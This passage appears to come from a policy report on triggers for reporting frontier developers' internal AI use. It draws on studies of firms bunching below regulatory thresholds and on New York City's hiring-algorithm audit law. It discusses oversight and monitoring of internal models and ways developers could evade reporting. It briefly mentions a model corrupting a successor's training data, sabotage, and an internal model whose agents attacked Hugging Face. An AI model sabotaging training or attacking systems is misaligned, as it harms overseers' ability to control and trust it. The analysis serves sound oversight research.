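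With other risks, such as a model corrupting its successor's training data, the developer may not notice the effect for months. A 24-hour reporting period would start only when the developer discovered the fault, and by then the successor might already be training another model.

Some important changes have no harmful effect to report. A developer might give an agent permission to merge training code without review, or find that AI has doubled the speed of its research. Both would interest a government worried about losing oversight, but neither is an incident. NIS2's phrase "capable of causing" does not cover them, because it applies only after an incident has occurred. A regulator would need a rule that made the agent's new permission itself reportable to learn of it before anything went wrong.

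## How firms stay below pollution, merger and company-size thresholds

A disclosure rule based on a model's users, permissions or training computation can require a report before anything goes wrong, but developers can avoid reporting by staying below the threshold. AI disclosure laws are too new to show how often this happens. Factories, merging companies and small listed firms have faced numerical thresholds for decades, and economists have measured how many end up just below the cutoff.

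### A small model of avoidance

Suppose a law requires a report on any unreleased model that more than 100 employees use. A developer above the threshold can either report or cut off enough employees to get back to 100. Let *T* be the threshold, *x* the number of users the developer wants, *k* the cost of removing one user, and *c* the full cost of reporting, including any secrets the report exposes. The developer avoids the report if

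*k*(*x* − *T*) < *c*, which means *x* < *T* + *c*/*k*

If cutting off a user costs a developer $20,000 in lost work and a report costs $500,000, then *c*/*k* is 25. A developer with 120 users cuts off 20 of them, because losing $400,000 of work is cheaper than reporting. A developer with 140 users reports, because cutting off 40 would cost $800,000. Developers that wanted between 101 and 124 users all end up at 100, which leaves an excess of developers at the threshold, which economists call "bunching", and a gap above it.

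The cost of reporting, *c*, depends partly on who reads the report. If publication raised *c* to $2 million because competitors would learn from the report, any developer with fewer than 200 users would get under the threshold. If a confidential report cost $200,000, only developers with fewer than 110 users would.

Splitting a model can be much cheaper than shrinking its use. Suppose the developer can make a slightly different version for $100,000 and count its users separately. Five versions with 100 users each would serve 500 employees, and the four extra versions would cost $400,000, still less than a report. If firms can avoid a threshold only by shrinking, the regulator mostly loses cases just above it, but it may lose the largest cases too if firms can split or relabel cheaply.

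### Measuring the excess below a threshold

Researchers can't observe how many firms would be just below the threshold without the rule, so they estimate the number. They count the firms in narrow size bands, fit a smooth curve to the counts far from the threshold, and extend the curve across the threshold. The excess is the actual number of firms just below the threshold minus the number the curve predicts.

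*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) applies this method to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 of the act requires managers to assess their company's internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check the result. The SEC repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with a "public float" (the value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

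Dharmapala took companies' public floats from their filings and counted them in bands of $1 million. For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million. The actual count was 151 higher, an excess of about 13%. There was no detectable excess before the act and almost none after 2009. The companies that bunched had reduced their float by at most about $1.2 million.

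This last figure corresponds to *c*/*k* in the model, and only that ratio can be estimated from bunching. A small excess could therefore mean that the audits were cheap or that reducing the float was expensive. Dharmapala thinks the result casts some doubt on claims that the rules are very burdensome, since other research suggests that companies can manage their float without prohibitive expense. The timing fits this view. The exemption became permanent in 2010, which should have made staying small more valuable, yet the bunching disappeared.

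Bunching can also be large. Under the US Clean Air Act, plants that could emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year usually face stricter standards and more enforcement. Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, studied 46,348 facilities in nine states and found a clear excess of facilities below the threshold. They estimate that the smallest plant to accept the stricter rules could emit 123.6 tons a year. In the simple model, *c*/*k* is therefore about 24 tons, so a plant may cut its potential emissions to get below the threshold even if they would otherwise be as much as 24% above it. The equivalent figure for the companies near $75 million is under 2%.

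A cluster below a threshold can have an innocent cause, such as managers' habit of reporting round numbers. Researchers therefore check whether the cluster appeared when the rule was introduced (as Dharmapala did) or whether it moves when the threshold moves.

### Firms that really shrink

Some firms stay below a threshold by giving up growth. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compares companies exempt from the early Section 404 deadlines with similar companies that had already crossed the $75 million threshold. The second group had little reason to shrink, because they could leave the stricter category only if their revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years. The paper also compares both groups with companies of the same kinds in 1999–2001, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

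After the act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely, relative to the comparison group, to have a float below $75 million a year later. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. A company's exemption depended on its float on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter, and exempt companies disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were saving shareholders the cost of compliance or protecting themselves from scrutiny.

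European private companies can avoid some disclosure by staying small. Most countries require them to publish more of their accounts once they exceed two of three limits, on assets, sales and employees, for two years in a row. In *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018) examined companies in 12 countries from 2003 to 2011. They estimate that at least 8% of the companies that would have been just above a threshold shrank to avoid publishing an income statement, and at least 4% to avoid an audit.

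The companies that managed their assets to keep the income statement private gave up about 6.5% of those assets on average. A company could reduce its assets by selling unpaid customer invoices at a discount and using the money to repay debt, which Bernard and colleagues calculate would cost about 8% of a year's earnings. To keep its employee count down, a company could pay overtime or hire workers through an agency, though temporary workers in Germany typically cost two to three times as much as employees.

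These companies already had to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities, so publication added little paperwork. The main drawback was that competitors could read the accounts. Bunching at the disclosure thresholds occurred mostly in the years after an EU directive put company accounts on websites, while bunching at the audit thresholds showed no such pattern. This is the best evidence here for keeping reports on internal AI use confidential, since AI developers also worry about competitors.

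### Firms that change the label

Other firms change what the regulator counts but leave the underlying activity much the same. Some companies near the $75 million threshold did this with their shares. Dharmapala cites a 2016 study that found companies facing higher audit costs classified more of their shares as belonging to insiders, which lowered their reported float without any shares changing hands.

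Merging companies can also stay below a threshold by adjusting the price of a deal. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, they must notify the US antitrust agencies before completing a merger above a certain value. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. Many were for private companies, whose value is easier to negotiate. According to the paper, the contracts often moved part of the value out of the stated price, for example into payments that depended on later events or into jobs for the target's managers.

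After these deals, share values, profit margins and product prices rose at the buyers and their competitors. This suggests that some of the deals reduced competition, which notification is supposed to help prevent.

When a plant falls below a pollution threshold, it is not always clear whether it has cut its pollution or only its official figure. That figure is the plant's potential to emit, which depends on its design, its pollution controls and any legal limit on its operating hours. A new filter reduces pollution, but a limit on hours may not if the plant never ran that long. In the data from Ozaltun and colleagues, actual emissions near the threshold were only about a fifth of potential emissions, so many plants could lower the official figure without polluting less.

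### What the regulator stops seeing

When firms drop below a threshold, the remaining reports can make progress look greater than it is. US factories must disclose their releases of a listed toxic chemical only if they use more than a set amount of it. A factory that used 10,500 pounds of a solvent last year and 9,900 pounds this year may disappear from the data while releasing almost as much as before.

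Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated the size of this problem in Massachusetts, where factories also report how much of each chemical they use and can explain why they stopped reporting it. Between 1990 and 1999, a factory reported a chemical one year and not the next in 3,758 cases. Factories gave a reason in about a third of these cases, and in two-thirds of those they said they still used the chemical but in amounts below the threshold.

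Up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases may have come from factories that stopped reporting, according to Bennear. Rankings that sorted factories into four groups by their releases may have put them in the wrong group up to 45% of the time. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that factories below the threshold kept releasing their last reported amount indefinitely, and they include factories whose reason for not reporting was inferred by a statistical model. Factories that said they had dropped below the threshold account for about 15% of the fall in total releases. A missing report also doesn't prove avoidance, because a factory may have used less of a chemical for ordinary business reasons.

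When a regulator raises a notification threshold, it can stop detecting cases that fall below the new one. In 2001 the minimum deal size for US merger notification rose from $15 million to $50 million (*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*). Wollmann (2019) compared deals that became exempt with deals that did not in *Stealth Consolidation*. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Wollmann attributes essentially all of the rise to companies' response to the weaker scrutiny.

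Stapp (2019) points out in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the study does not show what these mergers did to prices. Later research did measure the harm in one industry, kidney dialysis. Mergers exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement and lowered the quality of care, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost about $10 million and produced about $2 billion in benefits.

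Activity below a threshold can do harm even when nobody has manipulated its size. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) studied unreported mergers in which the target was a listed company, so the parties had little room to adjust the price. Research spending and patenting fell after these mergers compared with reported ones, and competition decreased. A rule against avoidance would not have covered these deals, because the threshold itself was too high.

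### Times and places that nobody measures

Firms and officials can also move an activity to a time when nobody is checking. Many US air monitors record pollution on only one day in six, and the government publishes the schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that the air near these monitors was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days than on monitored days.

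That average gap is small, but it grew when a city was at high risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the temporary improvement. Because pollution really did fall on those days, the data were accurate for the one day in six that was monitored but misleading for the year as a whole.

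Companies can also move pollution between places. The Clean Air Act's ozone rules apply in only some counties. *Intrafirm Leakage*, a working paper from the CESifo research network, finds that companies with plants in both kinds of county cut pollution at the regulated plants and increased it at the unregulated ones. The increase, together with the relocation of some plants, fully offset the cuts.

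### The same tactics in AI

The clearest case of threshold avoidance in AI so far concerns chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with data transfer slow enough to fall below the transfer-speed limit. A year later the US government dropped that limit, and the new rule covered the A800.

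There seems to be no published case of an AI developer that cut a training run, split a model or limited its user numbers to avoid reporting under a disclosure law, so the tactics below are predictions based on other industries.

| Possible tactic in AI | Closest documented case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a training run just under a computation limit | Companies that invested less to stay under $75 million | Count later training and related runs together |
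| Split one system into several models | Companies that moved pollution between plants | Combine models that work as one system |
| Hold the number of users below a limit | European firms that could hire agency workers | Count contractors and automated users, averaged over time |
| Describe an agent as supervised when it is not | Shares reclassified as belonging to insiders | Define autonomy by what the agent can do, and check logs |
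| Move work to unmeasured times or teams | Dirtier air on unmonitored days | Unannounced checks |

The computation threshold is probably the hardest of these to avoid. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would have to cut it by two-thirds to get under SB 53's threshold of 10^26, and the lost capability would far outweigh the savings in paperwork. A developer planning 1.05 × 10^26 operations might trim the run slightly. Companies near the threshold could therefore escape coverage, but the leading ones would remain covered.

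Leading developers could also use splitting to stay below a threshold. SB 53 counts the operations behind each model separately. A developer could train two models with 8 × 10^25 operations each and have them work together as one agent. Training them would take 1.6 × 10^26 operations in total, but arguably neither would be a frontier model under the law. The EU counts everything from one large pre-training run as a single model, which would stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting off versions, but not by training two models separately.

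User counts are easier to manipulate. Forty engineers could send their requests through one internal tool that appears in the records as a single user. If the law counted users on the last day of each quarter, the developer could suspend access for that day, much as the companies near $75 million concentrated their bad news before the day that determined their status.

Autonomy thresholds may be even easier to stay below, because the developer writes the description. If a company must report when an agent merges code "without human review", it could have an engineer approve 300 changes at once without reading them. The agent would have as much autonomy as before, and *k* in the model would be close to zero.

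If a law required reports only on monitored use, a developer would also have a reason to leave gaps in its monitoring. OpenAI had such a gap in the tests behind the Hugging Face breach, though its public account does not suggest that the gap was deliberate.

### Remedies and their limits

Laws usually counter splitting by adding together things that a company would prefer to count separately. SB 53, for example, includes affiliates' revenue and the computation used for later fine-tuning in its totals. A law on internal use could also combine models that share tools, memory or a task. It would need to define "share" clearly, because developers would otherwise dispute which models count together.

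A broader remedy is an anti-avoidance clause, which requires the regulator to ignore any arrangement made to escape the rule. Such a clause covers tactics nobody predicted, but the regulator must prove the company's purpose. US merger rules have long had one, but Kepler and colleagues still found 40% more deals than expected below the threshold. A company can nearly always give a business reason for a delayed payment, and a developer could give one for training two smaller models.

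Unannounced checks address the problem Zou found. An AI regulator could ask for an agent's permissions and activity logs from dates it chose only after they had passed, so that the developer could not prepare. Developers would have to keep the logs, and the regulator would need a legal right to see them.

Legislators can also make it harder to leave a reporting category than to enter it, as the SEC did for companies above $75 million. This prevents a developer from dropping in and out of the rules every quarter, but it also gives companies just below the threshold a stronger reason to stay there, because crossing it has longer-lasting consequences. Measuring several things over a longer period doesn't fully solve the problem either. European companies still bunched below the limits, even though they had to exceed two of three for two years before the rules applied.

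Lowering the threshold catches more cases but produces many more reports. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, while the reported amount rose by only 19%. A legislature can limit the number of extra reports by lowering the threshold only for the most dangerous cases. Massachusetts General Laws' *Threshold Amounts for Toxic or Hazardous Substances* (2021) set a threshold of 25,000 pounds a year for manufacturing or processing most listed chemicals, but 1,000 pounds for those of higher hazard. An AI law could likewise set a low threshold for the number of users of helpful-only models and a higher one for models with normal safeguards.

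A regulator also needs a way to learn about cases below the threshold. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered large technology companies to disclose past acquisitions that had been too small to report, according to ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023). An AI regulator with a similar power could ask every large developer for a one-time list of its internal models. It could also copy Massachusetts and ask a developer that stops reporting a model to explain why, though it should make the answer compulsory.

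These powers matter more in AI because the statistical method would not work. Dharmapala had more than a thousand observations near one threshold, and Ozaltun and colleagues had tens of thousands of plants, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If three of them reported 95 users each, nobody could say how many would have done so without the rule, and the regulator would have to look at how each company arrived at its number.

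A legislature could instead replace the number with a general standard, which leaves developers no exact figure to stay under. But a company can avoid a standard without changing anything it does, by deciding that the standard does not apply. Listed companies can do this when they consider a cyberattack immaterial, and employers can do it under New York City's law on hiring algorithms.

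## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some of their hiring software audited for bias and to publish the results, but employers decide whether the law covers their software. The city has enforced it since July 5, 2023, much longer than any US state has enforced a law on internal use of frontier models. Researchers and state auditors have examined how well it works.

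### The audit, the summary and the notice

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that uses machine learning or similar methods to give a candidate a score, classification or recommendation. Some of these tools sort resumes, and others rate candidates for "cultural fit". New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021) allows an employer to use such a tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool will assess.

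The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), gives the example of a tool that selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants. The "impact ratio" for Black applicants is the second rate divided by the first, or about 0.84. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer that publishes the result to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although other discrimination laws still apply.

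An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so penalties for continuous use could reach about $547,500 a year.

### The meaning of "substantially assist or replace"

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP's final rule narrows this phrase to three situations, in which the employer does one of the following:

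- relies solely on the tool's output;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment.

If an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 34%, and an interview and past experience 33% each, the law covers the tool. If the employer then lowers the score's weight to 32% and raises the other two to 34%, the law no longer covers the tool, although the software is the same and the hiring decisions will hardly change. Nobody outside the company could see the difference. Employers that don't use numerical weights have even more freedom in how they describe their decisions.

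In September 2023, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that some companies were using this freedom. Paul White, who audits employers' workforce practices, said several clients had put their audits aside after the final rule came out, because they thought their staff were involved enough in the decisions. Some of these positions may be wrong. The lawyer K.C. Halm pointed out that if a tool discards hundreds of resumes and leaves 30 for people to read, the employer has arguably relied solely on the tool to reject the rest. One of the rule's examples also requires an audit for a tool that only screens resumes at an early stage.

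Companies also discussed not using the tools for jobs in New York City, which would be a lawful way to avoid an audit. Others may have given the audit results only to candidates, which is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement that employers publish a summary on their websites.

### The search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested what a job seeker could find out. They started with employers that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and employers from a pilot study, and removed those with no likely connection to New York City. They randomly sampled 391 of the remaining 511. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked everything the students found and emailed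 employers to ask what the search had missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit summary and a notice. The count of notices is probably too low, because employers may send them by mail or email and the students did not apply for jobs. The count of audits is more reliable, because employers must post the summaries online. If anything, the sample may overstate how common published audits are, because it drew partly on a pilot study that had looked for them. The sample is also weak evidence about employers that rarely hire university graduates.

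Twenty-six employers replied to the emails. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

When a company has published nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and the law treats these explanations differently.

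| Possible explanation | Breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by mail or email | No, but it must still post the audit |
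| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the rule requires clear and conspicuous posting |

The researchers could not calculate a compliance rate because they didn't know how many employers the law covered. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit. If only those 14 used covered tools, every covered employer had posted one. If 200 employers used covered tools, only 7% of them had. Fleischer-Black cites studies in which about 75% of large companies used hiring algorithms, but those figures don't show how many companies gave the algorithms enough weight for the law to apply.

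The same freedom may make the published audits look too favorable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which may cost the employer more than the city's penalties. Some companies did publish poor results, including the insurer The Hartford, where Fleischer-Black found ratios as low as 0.33, though from groups of fewer than ten applicants.

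### The state comptroller's audit

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but job applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives a score. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said it had no expertise in AI and had received no new resources for the law, and she described its approach as "education-first".

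The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department found one case of noncompliance in 32 bias audits that companies had posted online, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. That is a large gap for documents anyone could read. Checking whether an employer had weighed a score honestly would be harder, because the evidence is inside the company.

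DLA Piper reports that DCWP did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. According to Hoodline (2026), DCWP received only two complaints about the tools during the period, but this is poor evidence that employers were complying, since most of the test calls didn't reach DCWP.

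Neither review seems to have covered employers that had posted nothing. Reading published audits more carefully would improve those audits, but it would not show which of these employers should have published one.

### Changes in 2026

DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. An interview could help the department learn how much an employer relies on a score, but the department must first choose which employers to question.

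The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Those subpoenas could matter a great deal, although Wright and colleagues point out that Local Law 144 itself gives the department no power to investigate proactively.

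The trigger seems not to have changed. On its page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department still refers to the 2023 rule and asks the public to report employers that break it. In May, a City Council bill proposed an AI oversight office with its own complaint portal. Another measure, New York City Council's *No. 25*, requires a study of how these tools affect employees but uses Local Law 144's definition of them. The study may miss much of the tools' use unless it also examines those that employers consider outside the law.

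### Lower triggers for hiring tools

Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and that employers post audits in one public database. Illinois has proposed a similarly low threshold under a separate state law on AI in employment. According to Paul Hastings' *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*, employers would generally have to notify employees whenever they use AI "to influence or facilitate" a covered decision.

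These triggers leave less room for argument, because it is harder for an employer to claim that a score had no influence than that it had slightly less influence than an interview. But they would also cover tools that hardly affect anyone's chances of being hired. New York City's trigger does give employers a reason to rely less on software, which may be a benefit if they actually do so.

### Silence about "extensive" internal use

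California's SB 53 gives developers similar freedom because it requires a review before "extensive" internal use without defining "extensive." Suppose a developer's regular summary to the state includes nothing about a model that writes training code. The developer may have no such model, or it may have skipped the review because it decided the use was not extensive. Either may be lawful. But the developer may also have broken the law by skipping a required review or leaving an assessment out of the summary. The state would see the same summary in every case.

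Requiring developers to report non-coverage would make a missing disclosure easier to interpret. A developer would have to list the internal models whose use it does not consider extensive, and justify each decision with facts such as the number of users, the hours that agents work and the systems they can change. Leaving a model off the list would be a violation whether or not its use was extensive.

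Outsiders need a company's reasons to check whether a claimed exemption is valid. In the New York City study, 23 employers said that the law did not apply to them, and the researchers could not tell whether they were right. Other employers had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. Wright and colleagues could tell that this was not enough for an exemption, because the law also covers tools that are given more weight than any other criterion. A regulator could likewise reject a developer's claim that a model is exempt because only 20 people use it, if the model also runs thousands of automated tasks a day.

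This duty would need a list of models that does not depend on developers' judgment of which ones are significant. If developers had to list only their "significant" internal models, they could omit a model by deciding it was insignificant. SB 53's computation threshold would be a better basis for the list, although developers could still argue over whether two versions count as one model. The law would also need a penalty for false statements about use, because SB 53 punishes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might argue that a wrong user count is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

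### A few developers instead of thousands of employers

Requiring employers to report that the law doesn't cover them would be a burden in New York City, where thousands might have to file, many only to say that they use no hiring algorithm. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI. If five developers each listed 30 internal models, a state office would receive 150 entries, few enough for its staff to read them all and question the companies.

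With so few developers, a regulator would also notice if one of them filed nothing. Without access to the developer's records, it would less easily notice that a filing had left out a model. Hiring tools are more visible than internal models because applicants encounter them and vendors advertise them.

Frontier developers would have less excuse than employers for getting the answer wrong. Most employers that use hiring tools rent them from vendors and may not know how the tools work, while a frontier developer builds its own models and can record what they do. Developers would also have less reason to leave an internal use out of a confidential report than employers have to hide a poor audit from the public, because competitors and most potential plaintiffs would not see the report.

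## Proposed triggers for reporting internal AI use

Researchers, advocacy groups and legislators have proposed several triggers that could replace "extensive" internal use. Some compare an internal model with the developer's released products. Others depend on the work the model does, or on how much of its research the developer has automated with AI. Most proposals from researchers and advocacy groups also require quarterly reports, so their triggers mainly determine how soon a regulator learns of a change between reports.

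### A model riskier than anything released

Under Delaney and colleagues' April 2026 guide, a developer first asks whether an internal system poses a higher risk than any system it has released. The internal system would if it were more capable, had fewer safeguards (as a helpful-only model does), or was trained with a new method that made misaligned behavior harder to rule out. The guide gives the example of a method that produces a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of human language, which would leave staff no written reasoning to check.

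If the answer is yes, the developer asks whether its last safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Delaney and colleagues want it to cover the means, motive and opportunity for a model to misbehave or for an employee to misuse it. Suppose a developer argues that a model has little opportunity for sabotage because people review all the code it writes. If staff stop reviewing some of that code, the argument weakens, and the developer must send the regulator an update within 14 days. If the rest of the argument still holds, the update can cover only what has changed. If three months pass without such a change, the developer files a quarterly report that may largely repeat the last one.

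This deadline could alert regulators to internal use much sooner. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. If the 14 days ran from the first day of internal use, the report would have been due by March 10, four weeks before the announcement. Under a purely quarterly schedule, a regulator that had received a report on February 23 might not have received another until late May.

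The report would contain test results, records of misbehavior, the model's permissions, and how much of its code enters the company's systems without human review. The confidential annex would add the number of staff who have access to versions with reduced safeguards. The developer would also have to give the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain why it left out any of the listed evidence. Without an explanation, a regulator could not tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment, much as researchers in New York City could not interpret a missing bias audit.

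One problem with this trigger is that its baseline moves whenever the developer releases a riskier product. Suppose a regulator could score risk, and a company's riskiest product scored 60 and an internal model scored 70. The internal model would be in scope, but it would drop out if the company released a product that scored 75, even though the model was as risky as before. The trigger may also miss expanded permissions. Delaney and colleagues count a released model with expanded access as internal use, but their examples of higher risk do not mention access, and they say that adding a single tool does not bring a system into scope. A developer that lets a released model merge training code could cite this as a reason not to report it.

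Delaney and colleagues defend the relative test because released models already create some risk, so a safety case should concentrate on what internal use adds. This is reasonable for misuse, since an employee who wanted help with a weapon could use the released model instead. It is less convincing for sabotage, since a model serving customers cannot corrupt the developer's next training run. Their proposal provides some protection against both problems. They intend the quarterly report to catch small changes that add up, and they advise developers of models above SB 53's computation threshold to file at least a brief report even when the relative test does not require one.

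### Models that perform privileged tasks

Charnock and colleagues avoid the moving baseline by covering any model that performs privileged tasks, such as writing training code or generating training data. A developer would report whenever its use of these models changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. It would also report each new privileged use, even if it thought its existing safety case covered the risk. For example, it would report if a model that had only written training code started to grade other models' answers.

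| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing that goes to internal models |
| Usage | The kinds of task; whether agents run without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days |
| Safeguards | Monitoring systems, and the results of attempts to defeat them |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

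Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that they consider useful and fairly easy to provide: the worrying behaviors that the developer monitors and how it plans to respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, the safeguards in place, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Only the last item is a number, so it would be the easiest to compare from one quarter to the next.

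The public would receive a high-level report, while regulators or trusted evaluators such as METR would receive the details. Charnock and colleagues considered putting this information in the safety reports that accompany new products, which would be more convenient for developers. They prefer a separate periodic report because a product's safety report could leave out research that did not contribute to that product.

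The privileged-task test might cover nearly every model that engineers use at a company where AI writes most of the code. But it could miss a model that does no privileged work. OpenAI's Internal Model 1 was being evaluated, not running an evaluation, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a developer could argue that such a model was outside the definition.

The trigger also includes the term "significant change", which Charnock and colleagues leave for future work to define. They suggest that a change might be significant if it invalidated the safety case, as in the guide by Delaney and colleagues. The developer would then make much the same judgment under both proposals, except that an inspector could use records to establish whether there was a new privileged task. Charnock and colleagues also concede that changes may be so frequent that developers rush their reports or file them improperly.

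In response to the objection that a developer could understate its risks, they argue that it has only weak incentives to mislead. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a safety framework, which gives regulators a written record to use if its claims later prove false. That record is useful only if someone can find out what the developer actually did, and the Midas Project could not do so for Internal Model 1.

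### Measures of research automation

A trigger could also depend on how much of a developer's research AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Alan Chan and four co-authors, proposes ways to track this. Delaney and colleagues include several of them in a longer list of evidence about what a model contributes to research, and Charnock and colleagues cite the paper when discussing human oversight. Neither group turns the measures into numerical triggers, so the thresholds below are only illustrations.

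| Measure | Possible trigger | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on experiments that AI designed and coded | Share rises 10 percentage points since the last report | Staff and models often design an experiment together |
| Spending on models for research, compared with researchers' pay | Spending exceeds pay | Falling prices hide growth in the work done |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Yearly improvement doubles | Includes discoveries made by people |
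| AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks | AI alone matches the mixed teams | Costly, and the tasks may not resemble real research |
| Human review of changes to the training process | Share falls 10 points since the last report | Reviewers may approve changes without reading them |
| AI's role in major decisions, such as approving a training run | First decision that AI makes | A manager may sign whatever the model recommends |
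| Staff surveys of how much AI speeds up their work | Median answer doubles | Answers depend on the wording of the question |

The choice of unit can determine whether a trigger works. If the computing power needed to reach a given score falls by a fraction *r* in a year, the same hardware achieves

1 / (1 − *r*)

times as much as before. A fall of 50% doubles what the hardware can do, and a fall of 75% quadruples it. A fall of 90% multiplies it by 10, and a fall of 95% by 20. Moving from 50% to 75% and moving from 90% to 95% both double the yearly improvement. But a rule that required a report when the percentage rose by 10 points would catch the first change and miss the second, when progress was much faster.

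Measures based on money have a similar flaw. Suppose a developer spends $300 million a year running models for research and $600 million on researchers' pay. If the price of model output halves and the developer buys twice as much, AI may do twice as much of the research while the ratio of model spending to pay stays at one half.

Human review and AI's role in decisions are probably the best triggers in the table. Both directly concern loss of oversight, and a developer can keep records of them. But either could become a formality, so the law would need to define real review.

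### A material change in automation

Such a definition appears in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group's August 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Whether oversight counts as meaningful would depend on conditions that include the following:

- people can and do intervene before the AI's work enters the wider research process;
- the volume and speed of that work leave supervisors time to assess each action;
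- supervisors have enough information and resources to check that the system is safe;
- the review procedure gives people real control over the AI's decisions.

An engineer who approved 300 changes unread would fail the second condition, even though the company's records showed a human approval for each one.

The blueprint adapts the SEC's system of quarterly reports and Form 8-K. A developer would report quarterly on the automation of its AI research and file an extra report within four business days of discovering a material shift. Under the SEC's cyber rule, the deadline instead runs from when a company decides that an incident is material. A developer could still argue about when it discovered a gradual change.

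Each report would give figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work that people examine. A developer's own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' time its agents replace, would only supplement these figures. Developers would send the reports to a federal regulator in confidence and publish summaries only of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, which Americans for Responsible Innovation considers less commercially sensitive than the rest.

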